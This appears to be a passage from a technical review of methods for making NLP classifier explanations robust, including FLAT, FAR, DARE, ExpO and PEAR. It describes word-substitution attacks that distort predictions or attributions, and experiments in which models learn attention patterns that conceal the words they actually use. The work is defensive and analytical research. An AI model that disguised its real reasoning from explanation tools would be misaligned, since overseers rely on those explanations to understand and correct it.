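Unlike an ordinary classifier, FLAT uses masks, attacked texts and a penalty. Chen and Ji tried to separate the effects of the two regularising terms for one model, an LSTM on SST-2 with TextFooler as the attack.

| | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy reward and importance penalty | 84.79% | 17.76% |
| Entropy reward only | 83.96% | 9.99% |
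| Importance penalty only | 84.34% | 8.18% |
| Neither | 84.40% | 8.35% |

Adding the penalty to a model that already has the entropy reward raises accuracy under attack by nearly eight points. Without the reward, the penalty does not help. Chen and Ji observed that all the masks then move close to 1, which is the constant solution described earlier. Every word has almost the same importance, so the penalty is already near zero.

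The row with neither term also gives a rough idea of the noise. Chen and Ji point out that with all masks near 1 and no penalty, FLAT is almost the same as ordinary adversarial training. But accuracy under attack is 8.35% in this row and 12.36% with ordinary adversarial training, a difference of four points between nearly equivalent procedures. The penalty's gain is only about twice that. The attacked texts also differ between rows, because each round attacks the latest version of the model.

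More importantly for rationale stability, Chen and Ji report only accuracy in the ablation. They checked that the penalty made φ vary less between synonyms, but they penalised that variation directly. They didn't compare attributions with and without the penalty, so the better agreement in the main results could come from the masks, the penalty or both.

They also tried giving synonyms equal importance without learning it from attacked texts. In a pilot with a CNN on AG News, they sorted the vocabulary into 10 to 50 groups of similar words and gave each group a single shared mask. Accuracy under TextFooler was below 2%, compared with 8.74% for the untreated CNN. But even with 50 groups, a vocabulary of nearly 22,000 words averages more than 400 words per group, far too many to be synonyms. A thesaurus with a few words per entry would have been a better test of whether the attacked texts are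 necessary.

### A score that ignores the sentence

A word has the same score, φ, in every sentence. But "moving" is strong evidence in "a moving story" and none in "a story about moving house". A high score lets an irrelevant word through in the second phrase, and a low score weakens real evidence in the first. The rationale scores in Atanasova and colleagues' model don't have this limit, because the network processes the whole document before scoring a sentence.

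The penalty can spread the problem to other words. Suppose attacks replace "moving" with "touching" in the first sentence and with "relocating" in the second. A model trained on the label loss alone would score "touching" 0.9 and "relocating" 0.5. If φ(moving) lies anywhere between those values, its differences from the two scores add up to 0.4. The penalty reaches zero only if all three words have the same score, which requires the model to underrate "touching" or overrate "relocating".

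Many of the word pairs that attacks produce are not synonyms in context. In one of Chen and Ji's examples, TextFooler changes "a treat" to "a cure" in a positive film review. FLAT would push the two words towards equal importance and count a positive label as correct for both versions.

Estimates of how common such pairs are depend on what raters are asked to compare. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, had people compare whole film-review sentences before and after the attack, and reported a similarity of 0.91 out of 1. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, highlighted the changed word in a short passage of news or Yelp text and asked whether the meaning was preserved. The average rating was above "somewhat agree" for only 24% of TextFooler's substitutions and 13% of those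 by PWWS. For PWWS, the share was 21% when raters saw the two words without context, which suggests that WordNet often supplies a synonym for the wrong sense. Hauser and colleagues argue that people overlook a bad substitution when they compare whole texts. Their method is more suitable here because FLAT's penalty acts on individual word pairs.

One score per word also fits BERT less well than smaller models. In 2020, Chen and Ji kept only the two highest-scoring words of each text. The CNN and LSTM made the same prediction as on the full text about 80% of the time. BERT did so less often, probably because it uses more of the context. In BERT, φ scales the embeddings only at the input, and later layers can still combine the words differently in each sentence.

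### Perturbed text without a penalty on explanations

The ablation doesn't show how much perturbed training texts alone can improve an explanation. *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence on this with a model called AT-BMC. The model has a shared BERT encoder, a classifier that predicts the label and a tagger that marks the rationale words. The tagger learns from human-marked rationales and also receives the predicted label.

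Li and colleagues perturb the training data in two ways. They make edited copies of the texts by changing names, places, numbers and contractions only outside the marked rationale. They also shift the word embeddings slightly in the direction that most increases the label loss, and apply an output-consistency penalty to the resulting change in the prediction. No loss term compares the rationales of two versions, but the edited copies keep their marked rationales, so the tagger learns to select the same words in both.

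The ablations show what each kind of perturbation adds. The figures are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations of about 0.3 to 0.6 points. Rationale F1 is scored here on words instead of sentences.

| | Movies accuracy | Movies rationale F1 | MultiRC accuracy | MultiRC rationale F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 93.1 | 47.7 | 63.9 | 54.7 |
| Edited copies only | 93.6 | 48.1 | 63.6 | 55.5 |
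| Embedding shifts only | 93.5 | 48.0 | 66.6 | 55.5 |
| Both | 94.0 | 50.6 | 67.7 | 57.3 |

By themselves, the edited copies raised rationale F1 by only 0.4 and 0.8 points, which is close to the variation between seeds, and had no clear effect on accuracy. Combined with the embedding shifts, they raised rationale F1 by nearly three points on both datasets. On MultiRC, most of the gain in accuracy came from the embedding shifts.

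Perturbed training can therefore improve rationales without penalizing differing explanations. This makes it more important that Atanasova and colleagues' experiment lacked a control that trained on masked documents without comparing their scores.

Rationale F1 measures plausibility, and Li and colleagues explicitly chose to test the robustness of predictions instead of whether rationales stay the same. They report that AT-BMC cut the success rate of PWWS attacks on 100 film reviews from 97% to 27%, which overstates the improvement. AT-BMC classified 38 of the reviews correctly under attack, so a 27% success rate would mean it had classified only 52 correctly beforehand. Its reported test accuracy is 94%, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Accuracy under attack, which rose from 3% to 38%, is a safer comparison.

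Ordinary adversarial training can also make explanations more faithful. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) trained BERT on predictions alone, using an attack that needed less compute and set stricter limits on the substitutes. Yoo and Qi then deleted the words that LIME ranked highest and measured how far the model's confidence fell. On IMDB, this score rose from 7.78 to 10.74, while clean accuracy rose from 93.97% to 94.49% over three runs. Paraphrasing the training texts by translating them into German and back lowered the score to 6.02, so extra text alone doesn't explain the gain. Yoo and Qi didn't measure whether explanations stayed the same after a synonym swap.

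Later defences suggest that a model can stay accurate under attack without an explanation penalty. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, penalise an upper limit on how much each input number can change the model's internal output. Their BERT model kept 90.6% accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler, compared with 10.3% without the defence. FLAT had raised BERT's accuracy from 3.84% to 28.35% on the same dataset and attack, though the models and test samples differ. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add a limit on how quickly the gradient changes, similar to the gradient consistency penalty that Han and colleagues used on images. This limit might also make gradient explanations more stable, but the experiments measure only predictions.

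## Training against attacks on explanations of medical text

Chen and Ji attacked a classifier's predictions and then checked the effect on its explanations. An attack can also target the explanation directly, changing which words appear important without changing the predicted label. In *DARE*, Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard (2023) measured how vulnerable medical text classifiers are to such attacks and trained classifiers to resist them. Their training method, FAR, penalises changes in the attributions, whereas FLAT penalised only differences in importance between synonyms.

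In one example, a patient taking the antidepressant Zoloft "didn't feel much better or happier". When "happier" was replaced with "anything", an ordinary classifier was still certain of the same rating, but many words that had counted towards that rating now counted against it. The cosine similarity between the attributions before and after the change was −0.32, where −1 would mean opposite directions.

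### The largest change per unit of edit

Attribution robustness describes how well attributions withstand the most harmful small edit. For a text s, the measure is

**r(s) = the maximum, over edited texts s′, of distance(A(s), A(s′)) / distance(s, s′)**

where A gives the attributions and s′ must be close to s and have the same predicted label. A high r means low robustness. An earlier attack, from Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, used only the numerator. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, added the division because a method that fails only after a large edit is more robust than one that fails after an edit nobody notices.

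In the medical experiments, the reported averages are consistent with an attribution distance of (1 − cosine similarity) / 2. The text distance is 1 minus a score from a language model trained to judge whether two clinical sentences mean the same. For the Zoloft review, the attribution distance is 0.66 and the similarity score is 0.99, so the ratio of attribution distance to text distance is 0.66 / 0.01 = 66. But the unrounded score could be anywhere from 0.985 to 0.995, which would put the ratio between 44 and 132. When the edit is tiny, the ratio depends heavily on the third decimal place of the similarity score.

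The worst case can also differ greatly from the average over random edits. Suppose a 100-word review has five possible substitutes for each word, giving 500 one-word edits. If 499 of them move the attributions by 0.02 and one moves them by 0.66, the average is 0.021 and the maximum is 0.66. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) defines both average and worst-case robustness. The worst case matters if someone is trying to manipulate the explanation. The synonym test by Zheng and colleagues was closer to measuring the average. Ivankay and colleagues report results for the medical classifiers only on edits that a search selected to disturb the explanation, so their results don't show how often an ordinary rewording would disturb it.

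### Searching for a harmful edit

The original version of FAR was for images, where an attack can follow the gradient to shift every pixel slightly and still produce a valid image. A slightly shifted word embedding usually doesn't correspond to any word, so an attack on text has to replace words with other real words.

Synonym lists are one source of replacement words, but they don't account for context and contain few medical terms. In a comparison by Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, the older attack, which used synonym embeddings, changed "press the delete key" to "newspaper the delete key", while a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from the words around it, suggested "hit the delete key". Such a model can learn a specialist vocabulary from unlabelled text. PubMedBERT, trained on biomedical publications, had the hidden word among its top five guesses 91% of the time on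 cancer research abstracts, compared with 79% for ordinary BERT.

The search, called DARE, proceeds as follows.

1. Rank the words by how strongly a small change to each would move the attributions, using gradients.
2. Take the highest-ranked word, skipping common words such as "the", and ask the language model for five substitutes.
3. Try each substitute, discard any that changes the predicted label, and keep the one that moves the attributions furthest.
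4. Continue down the ranking until the edits reach 5% of the words.

This search is greedy. It decides on each word before trying the next, so it can miss a more harmful combination. As printed, the algorithm also selects edits by how far they move the attributions, without dividing by the size of the edit. The reported r is therefore an estimate, and the true maximum may be higher.

A word that fits the context may still change the meaning. In a contraceptive review, the search turned "i so far do really like this birth control" into "i so i would not take this birth control". The similarity score was 0.91, and the model still predicted a high rating, although the edit should change both the rating and the explanation. If FAR trains on such edits, it teaches the model to keep its old explanation after the evidence has changed.

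### The inner search and the outer loss

FAR alternates between finding a harmful edit and adjusting the model to withstand it. The inner search looks for the edited text s′ that maximises

**(1 − γ) · classification loss(s′) + γ · distance(A(s), A(s′))**

It uses the DARE procedure without the rule that the label must stay the same, so an edit can score well by fooling the classifier, by disturbing its explanation, or both. The outer step then changes the model's weights to minimise

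**(1 − δ) · classification loss(s′) + δ · distance(A(s), A(s′))**

Both γ and δ lie between 0 and 1. Suppose δ is 0.7, the model gives the correct label of an edited review a probability of 0.6, and the attribution distance is 0.4. The loss is 0.3 × 0.51 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.43. Reducing the attribution distance to 0.1 would lower the loss by 0.21, while raising the probability to 0.9 would lower it by only 0.12. The explanation penalty therefore strongly influences training, unlike the very small penalty in FLAT.

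Ivankay and colleagues set δ to 0.85 for cancer abstracts and 0.7 for drug reviews. They list γ as 0.85 for the abstracts but 0 for the drug reviews. If γ was 0 for the drug reviews, the inner search ignored attributions and looked only for edits that increase the classification loss. They don't discuss this, so it could be deliberate or a mistake in the table.

The attributions in the loss come from integrated gradients, so training has to differentiate twice, as with Han and colleagues' gradient penalty. It must also store the calculations from several passes through the network.

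### How well attributions survived

The experiments cover three kinds of medical text.

- **Hallmarks of Cancer** has 1,852 research abstracts, each with any number of ten labels for biological features of cancer.
- **Drug Reviews** has 215,063 patient reviews, with ratings grouped into five classes.
- **MIMIC-III** has 59,647 hospital discharge summaries, averaging about 2,500 words, with labels for the 50 most frequent diagnosis codes.

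For abstracts and summaries with several labels, an edit must leave the whole set of predicted labels unchanged, and the explanation is the sum of the attributions for those labels.

Ivankay and colleagues compared ordinary training, adversarial training and FAR. For adversarial training they used Yoo and Qi's method, which trains on edits that increase the classification loss and does not compare explanations. The table gives the average cosine similarity between attributions before and after a DARE attack. Of the attribution methods, Saliency uses the plain gradient, and DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity with its activity on a reference input.

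| | Ordinary | Adversarial | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer abstracts, integrated gradients | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Cancer abstracts, DeepLIFT | −0.09 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Cancer abstracts, saliency | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Cancer abstracts, attention | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Drug reviews, integrated gradients | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Drug reviews, DeepLIFT | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Drug reviews, saliency | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
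| Drug reviews, attention | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

FAR did best in every row. Its training used only integrated gradients, so the benefit extended to other attribution methods, but unevenly. DeepLIFT improved greatly on drug reviews, while saliency gained only 0.02 to 0.03 over adversarial training. The measured r fell by 38% to 76% compared with ordinary training.

On drug reviews, adversarial training raised the similarity of integrated gradients by only 0.01, so training on harmful edits alone was not enough. The penalty on attributions may explain why training that included it worked better.

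Comparisons between attribution methods are less meaningful. Attention weights are never negative, so their cosine similarity can't fall below zero. Two unrelated lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a similarity of about 0.75, which is higher than the ordinary models' scores for attention. A score of 0.66 for attention is therefore not evidence that attention is more stable than integrated gradients.

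There is no FAR result for MIMIC-III, the dataset closest to clinical use. Ivankay and colleagues describe computation as a bottleneck for FAR, and the dataset's long summaries would make that bottleneck worse. The attack could replace at most 0.5% of the words there, or about 12 in an average summary, but it reduced the similarity of the ordinary model's integrated gradients to 0.00.

Adversarial training left that similarity at 0.00, yet r improved from 2.8 to 2.5. This happened because the edits became larger, which lowered the average similarity score between original and edited summaries from 0.82 to 0.80. A lower r can therefore mean that an attack has to change the text more, even if the resulting explanations are no better.

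### Accuracy and the fairness of the comparison

The appendix gives classification results on the original texts and on texts edited to cause errors.

| F1 score | Ordinary | Adversarial | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer abstracts, original | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Cancer abstracts, attacked | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Drug reviews, original | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Drug reviews, attacked | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

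On cancer abstracts, FAR reduced F1 by nine points. Plain accuracy fell only from 95% to 92%, but it misses most of the damage because it counts every label the model correctly leaves out. Precision fell from 0.78 to 0.62 while recall stayed at about 0.9, so the FAR model found about as many true labels but added many more false ones. These extra labels might also have improved its stability score, because the explanation adds up the attributions for all predicted labels, and a sum over more labels may change less when one label changes.

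On the drug reviews, by contrast, both robust training methods raised F1 by two points, perhaps because they corrected overfitting. The ordinary model was 90% accurate but had an average loss of 0.68, about twice that of the other models, which suggests that it often made wrong predictions with high confidence. The drug dataset is also more than a hundred times larger than the cancer dataset, but two datasets aren't enough to tell whether size determines how robust training affects performance.

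The comparison between FAR and adversarial training doesn't isolate the effect of the attribution penalty. Attacked texts made up 60% of each FAR batch but only 30% of each adversarial batch. FAR also used much smaller batches, so with the listed settings it would have updated the model's weights about eight times as often on both datasets. These differences could affect the results, since Mehrpanah and colleagues found that the learning rate alone can make attributions much steadier. A fair control would keep FAR's batches and edits but set δ to 0.

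The test also closely resembles the training. For both datasets, the attack used the same language model, number of substitutes and 5% limit as FAR. Ivankay and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack might succeed where theirs failed. Smoothed explanations carry this risk too. Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022) found that they mainly resist attacks that add small changes to the input, and that combining these with other kinds of change can still manipulate them.

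### Where the cost of stability falls

Ivankay and colleagues assume that their attribution methods reflect the model's behaviour and leave open whether more stable attributions are also more faithful. Theoretical work suggests that this depends on whether one smooths the explanation or the model.

A model that outputs |x|, the distance of a number x from zero, has a gradient of −1 at x = −0.1 and +1 at x = 0.1. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an input, gives about −0.08 and +0.08 if the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The two explanations now almost agree, but both understate how strongly the output responds to x.

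Training could instead replace the model with a smoother one, whose gradient really is −0.08 and +0.08 at those points. The plain gradient would then be both stable and faithful. But this model would output 0.8 at x = 0, where the correct value is 0, so the error would now be in the prediction instead of the explanation.

In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) prove more generally that the robustness of an explanation depends on the robustness of the model. A robust model therefore gives robust explanations, with no drawbacks beyond any that came from making the model robust. For other models, smoothing makes explanations steadier but can make them less faithful, which Tan and Tian prove for SmoothGrad.

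The same conflict appears when the model is retrained rather than the input edited. Ye and Farnia show in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) that more smoothing makes explanations more stable under retraining but less faithful to the model's original gradient. In *On the Complexity Faithfulness Trade off of Gradient Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah (2025) attributes this to the fact that explanations smoothed after training describe a surrogate instead of the model itself.

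But instability can itself be a sign of unfaithfulness. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), an earlier version of the paper by Yeh and colleagues, proves that an explanation that changes much more than the model does must have a large error somewhere near the input. This is one reason moderate smoothing can make an explanation both steadier and more faithful.

These results weaken the argument in the position paper *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) that robust explanations should help researchers find faithful ones. Robustness can help rule out explanations that vary for no good reason, but it can't identify a faithful explanation by itself, since an explanation that is the same for every input is perfectly robust.

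### Penalising the model's shape: ExpO

Explanation-based optimisation (ExpO) is meant to make the model itself easier to explain. In *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2020) add one of two penalties to the task loss.

The fidelity penalty draws random points near an input, records the model's predictions there, and fits a linear model to them. It then penalises the average squared gap between the two:

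**task loss + λ · average of (f(x′) − g(x′))²**

Here f is the model, g is the linear fit and x′ is a nearby point. If f(x) = x² and the nearby points are −1, 0 and 1, the best line is flat at 2/3, and the average squared gap between f and the line is 2/9. If f is linear, the gap is zero. Training with this penalty makes LIME-style explanations more accurate because these explanations are linear fits and the penalty makes the model closer to linear.

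A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper summarised the other penalty, for stability, as encouraging the model to behave uniformly around each input, while the fidelity penalty encourages it to behave linearly. On that description, the stability penalty is an output-consistency penalty, which makes explanations steadier by making predictions for nearby inputs more alike.

Neither penalty searches for a worst case. Training with ExpO's random neighbours requires less computation than FAR's search, but may miss a rare harmful edit. The penalties also assume that inputs are numerical and can change by small amounts, so using them on text would require shifting embeddings or sampling word substitutions.

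A 2019 workshop version reports at least 25% better fidelity on standard numerical datasets and a medical classification task. On handwritten digits, stability improved by orders of magnitude. The weight λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, so a good result at one value doesn't mean that stronger regularisation would also be harmless. Plumb and colleagues also ran a user study to check whether better scores on these measures made explanations more useful.

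### Measured costs of smoother models

The penalties on changing gradients discussed earlier have a similar theoretical basis. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) shows that sufficiently limiting how fast a model's gradient changes between nearby inputs guarantees robust gradient attributions. For plain gradients, such a limit directly bounds a ratio like r. Its practical value depends on how much accuracy a model loses in meeting it.

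Recent image experiments have produced very different results. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) compared ordinary and adversarial training on three datasets. They measured faithfulness by removing highly ranked pixels and recording how much accuracy fell.

| | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary | 89.9% | 90.9% | 96.3% |
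| Accuracy, adversarial | 79.9% | 80.5% | 70.8% |
| Faithfulness, ordinary | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Faithfulness, adversarial | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.40 |

Adversarial training made explanations steadier when random noise altered the images. Faithfulness scores for integrated gradients, where higher is better, stayed about the same on one dataset and rose on the other two. As in the |x| example, the predictions got worse, with accuracy falling by 10 to 25 points.

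Another stability measure, the change in the explanation divided by the change in the model's output, worsened on all three datasets. Adversarial training makes the output change less, so this ratio can rise even when the explanation also changes less than before. Bhusal and colleagues partly reversed the increase by adding a filter that blurs the network's internal feature maps.

They also showed explanations to 65 graduate students, who rated their trust in the models' classifications from 1 to 5. The average was 2.02 for ordinary models and 3.08 for adversarially trained ones. The adversarially trained models were about ten points less accurate on the study's two datasets, so cleaner explanations can evidently increase people's trust in a worse classifier.

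Mehrpanah and colleagues found no such loss of accuracy on ImageNette. Adversarial training cut their measure of attribution sensitivity from 0.61 to 0.21, and accuracy was 78%, compared with 77% for ordinary training. Their ordinary model was far less accurate than the one Bhusal and colleagues trained, so it had less accuracy to lose and may have benefited more from regularisation. A more extreme change, replacing the network's activation functions with smoother ones after training, reduced sensitivity to 0.00 but also reduced accuracy to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes.

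Improving stability under one attribution method doesn't always improve it under others. For image transformers, Mehrpanah and colleagues found that techniques for stabilising gradients often fail to stabilise attention. Chen and colleagues tested a training reward for clear gaps between feature scores on a table of census records. In the version without a curvature term, the share of the top eight features that survived an attack rose from 87.6% to 97.5% for plain gradients, but fell from 71.8% to 57.3% for integrated gradients. FAR's success with four attribution methods on two medical datasets is encouraging but may not generalise.

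Evidence on faithfulness is mixed as well. Li and colleagues, whose training improved agreement between random seeds, also report better faithfulness scores on six text datasets with five attribution methods. But their training both smoothed the model and pulled attention towards gradient attributions, so smoothing may not explain all of the improvement. In image experiments, *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined models chosen for their robustness to misleading shortcuts. Some explanations became more faithful, but no training objective improved faithfulness consistently across datasets, architectures and attribution methods.

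A robust model reacts less to any deletion, so a fair comparison of faithfulness between two models must also measure the effect of removing random words. Suppose removing the top-ranked words lowers an ordinary classifier's confidence by 0.40 and a FAR classifier's by 0.30, while removing random words lowers it by 0.30 and 0.05. The ordinary classifier has the larger drop for top-ranked words, but the FAR explanations separate important words from the rest much better, with a difference of 0.25 between the two drops compared with 0.10. Applying this test to the cancer and drug classifiers would show whether FAR made their attributions more faithful or only harder to change.

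## Whether an explanation loss changes the decision or only the explanation

FAR made attributions harder to change, but this doesn't prove that the model bases its decisions on more stable evidence. Training can lower an explanation-consistency penalty in two ways. The model may learn to use the same evidence in both versions of a text, or it may keep using different evidence while the attribution method, which measures only one aspect of the model, highlights the same words in both.

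A loss on gradient explanations can change the explanation without changing the decision. Let x be the number of words of praise in a review, and let model A's score be x². Its gradient is 2x, so an edit that adds a third word of praise changes the gradient from 4 to 6. Model B's score is x² − x·sin(2πx)/π. The sine is zero at every whole number, so B gives every review the same score as A. But B's gradient is also zero at every whole number, so a penalty on changing gradients would be zero for B and positive for A. A trained network is unlikely to learn this exact function, but its gradients describe its response to tiny shifts in word embeddings that no real text produces, so the gradients can change while its predictions on real text stay the same.

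*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) attributes the general problem to standard training, which optimises prediction without tying any explanation to it. An explanation loss ties an explanation to the prediction, but only for the quantity it measures.

### Hiding words from attention

Pruthi and colleagues deliberately trained models whose attention hid the words they relied on. For each task they listed "impermissible" words and added this penalty to the task loss:

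**−λ · log(1 − a)**

Here a is the share of attention on the listed words. With λ = 1, the penalty is 0.69 when half the attention falls on them and 0.01 when 1% does.

In one task, they joined each SST film review to an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia and listed every word of the review as impermissible. Only the review expresses a sentiment, so a model that ignored it could only guess. Without the penalty, BERT was 90.8% accurate, and the attention head most focused on the review gave it 96.2% of its attention. With the penalty, that share fell below 0.001%, but accuracy was still 90.2%, so BERT must still have been using the review.

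The penalty changed only the explanation in the larger model, but it damaged the decisions of a much smaller one that applies attention directly to word embeddings. The smaller model's accuracy on the same task fell from 70.7% to 48.4%, which is no better than guessing. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that it had too few parameters to satisfy both parts of the loss.

A larger model can also use evidence that its attention weights don't show. In one experiment, an LSTM learned to identify a person's gender from pronouns while giving them almost no attention. It still classified more than 99% of the texts correctly after researchers set the remaining attention on pronouns to zero, because it had copied the information from the pronouns to neighbouring positions before the attention step.

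This experiment shows that a model can learn to change its explanation without changing its decision, but not how often this happens unintentionally in training. The penalty specified which words to hide, which a consistency penalty doesn't do.

### Training attention towards human rationales

Explanation regularisation has an honest aim: it trains a model's attributions to match the words that people marked as the reason for a label. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested whether this makes a classifier rely more on those words. The loss is

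**classification loss + λ · average |E(x) − human rationale|**

If people marked 4 of 20 words, the attention target is 1/4 for each marked word and 0 for the others.

Ferreira and colleagues trained a BERT variant on SST-2, guiding one of three attribution methods at a time: top-layer attention, attention rollout (which combines the attention weights of all layers), or the gradient multiplied by the input. They then examined the models with methods not used in training, including ALTI and DecompX, which trace each word's contribution through the whole network.

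The classifiers were trained in two ways. Joint training adds the classification and explanation losses and selects the settings that give the best classification. Constrained training keeps the explanation loss close to the lowest value the model can reach and minimises the classification loss within that limit.

The first three columns below show how well the attributions match human rationales. A score of 100 means that every marked word ranks above every unmarked one, and 50 is chance. The last column averages F1 over four other review datasets. All figures are averages over 15 seeds.

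| | Guided method, before → after | ALTI | DecompX | F1 on SST-2 | F1 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 59.0 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 90.1 |
| Attention, joint | 35.6 → 78.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 91.0 |
| Attention, constrained | 35.6 → 87.6 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 94.5 | 89.8 |
| Rollout, joint | 27.9 → 28.7 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 94.1 | 90.9 |
| Rollout, constrained | 27.9 → 89.1 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 88.1 |
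| Gradient × input, joint | 50.7 → 53.8 | 61.7 | 57.6 | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Gradient × input, constrained | 50.7 → 81.5 | 74.8 | 64.8 | 91.6 | 82.0 |

Joint training on attention raised the attention score by 43 points but hardly changed the DecompX score. In a layer-by-layer analysis, agreement with people improved only in the top layer, which the loss measured. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model can "hide" its use of other words in the lower layers.

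ALTI rose by 5.5 points, and by 9.3 under constrained training, but some of this rise may come directly from the altered top layer because ALTI's calculation includes the attention weights. When Ferreira and colleagues trained a model on the attention loss alone, without sentiment labels, ALTI reached 78.2 while DecompX fell to 53.0. A method that shares components with the guided one is therefore a weak check.

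Rollout covers every layer, so a model can less easily improve its rollout explanations without changing how it makes decisions. Joint training barely changed these explanations. Constrained training brought them closer to people's, and explanations from all the other methods also agreed better with people's, which is good evidence that the model now relied more on the marked words. Its F1 also fell by about three points on SST-2 and two on the other datasets.

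Joint training on attention raised F1 on the four datasets other than SST-2 by 0.9 points on average, though there was little evidence that the model relied more on the marked words. Part of the gain came from fewer bad runs. On the long film reviews, the standard deviation between seeds fell from 4.4 to 2.4 points. Three of the four datasets contain film or television reviews, so they differ from SST-2 more in length and style than in subject.

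### What carries over to consistency penalties

Explanation regularisation compares a model's explanations with human ones, whereas a consistency penalty compares the model's explanations of different inputs with each other. The finding about top-layer attention should carry over to consistency penalties, because it concerns where in the network the loss acts. If training can make one layer's attention match a human rationale without changing the lower layers, it can probably also make that layer's attention match between two versions of a review.

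A consistency penalty may not reduce accuracy as the human-rationale loss did. The human-rationale loss pushes the model to give up useful words that annotators didn't mark, whereas a consistency penalty lets it use any evidence, as long as it uses the same evidence in both versions. The results on other datasets don't show whether explanations are stable, because Ferreira and colleagues measured agreement with people, not whether explanations stayed the same after an edit.

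### Are sufficient rationales more useful?

*Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, published in November 2025, asked whether human rationales help a model more when they contain enough information to support the label by themselves. It measured this with

**sufficiency score = p(correct label, full text) − p(correct label, rationale only)**

A score near zero means that the rationale works about as well as the full text.

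The study covered BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo, each with 110 to 160 million parameters. The six datasets, in 14 versions, involved detecting arguments and hate speech, classifying sentiment, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and finding grammatical phrases and names. One training strategy taught a model to mark the rationale words. The other was the attention training mentioned earlier, which acts on the last layer and is much like the joint attention training by Ferreira and colleagues.

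Attention training did not clearly help more when rationales were more sufficient. For BERT, datasets with lower sufficiency scores tended to benefit more, but the correlation across six datasets was only −0.49 (p = 0.33). The other models showed at most a weak relationship. How well a model learned to mark rationale words was also unrelated to the sufficiency score.

For some models, individual texts with higher scores were more often classified correctly, the opposite of what the researchers expected. On arguments about unfamiliar topics, BERT's accuracy was 62 percentage points higher for the highest-scoring tenth of texts than for the lowest-scoring tenth. The researchers interpret high scores as a sign that words outside the rationale strongly affect the prediction.

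Part of this pattern follows from the formula. With two labels, a score can exceed 0.5 only if the model gives the correct label a probability above 0.5 on the full text, and so classifies the text correctly. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, for example, give a score of 0.6. A score below −0.5 likewise requires a wrong prediction on the full text. The paper reports these two thresholds as a finding about BERT, but they hold for any two-label model whose own probabilities are used to compute the score.

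A comparison in the appendix is more relevant to whether the decision changed. It scores how closely the rationales alone reproduce the full-text predictions, with scores near zero indicating a close match. If attention training had made BERT and Pythia rely more on the rationales, their scores should have moved closer to zero. Instead, the scores moved further from zero, became more spread out, or both. Attention training still raised BERT's F1 on unfamiliar topics from 0.69 to about 0.79, but the other three models did slightly worse on that task.

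The study also measured whether three models trained with different seeds gave the same labels. Agreement rose in 10 of the 14 versions for BERT and in 8 for Pythia. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the largest rise was 0.09, for BERT on hate speech, and the largest fall was 0.06, for Pythia on a grammatical task. If rises and falls were equally likely, 10 or more rises would occur about 9% of the time. Several versions also share the same texts, so even the BERT result is weak evidence of a real increase. The comparison covers only predicted labels, so it doesn't show whether the rationales became more stable across seeds.

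### Making two explanation methods agree

Different explanation methods often rank the same features differently. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the interviewed data scientists said they met such disagreements in their daily work. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, tried to reduce them by changing the model. Their Post hoc Explainer Agreement Regularizer (PEAR) compares two explanations of a single input:

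**(1 − λ) · task loss − λ · correlation(E₁(x), E₂(x))**

E₁ is the plain gradient and E₂ is integrated gradients. The correlation is a weighted average of the correlation between their scores and the correlation between the ranks of those scores. The printed formula adds this term instead of subtracting it, which is presumably an error because it would reward disagreement.

The experiments used small neural networks on three tabular datasets with six or seven features each. On California Housing, the share of feature pairs that the two explanation methods used in the loss ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. For LIME and SmoothGrad, which the loss did not use, it rose from 56% to 79%. Seven features make 21 pairs, so the second gain is about five pairs.

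The table shows the accuracy for different values of λ, with the same mixture of correlations throughout.

| | Bank Marketing | California Housing | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 74.4% | 81.5% | 73.3% |
| Network, λ = 0 | 79.1% | 84.9% | 81.3% |
| Network, λ = 0.5 | 79.0% | 83.2% | 80.1% |
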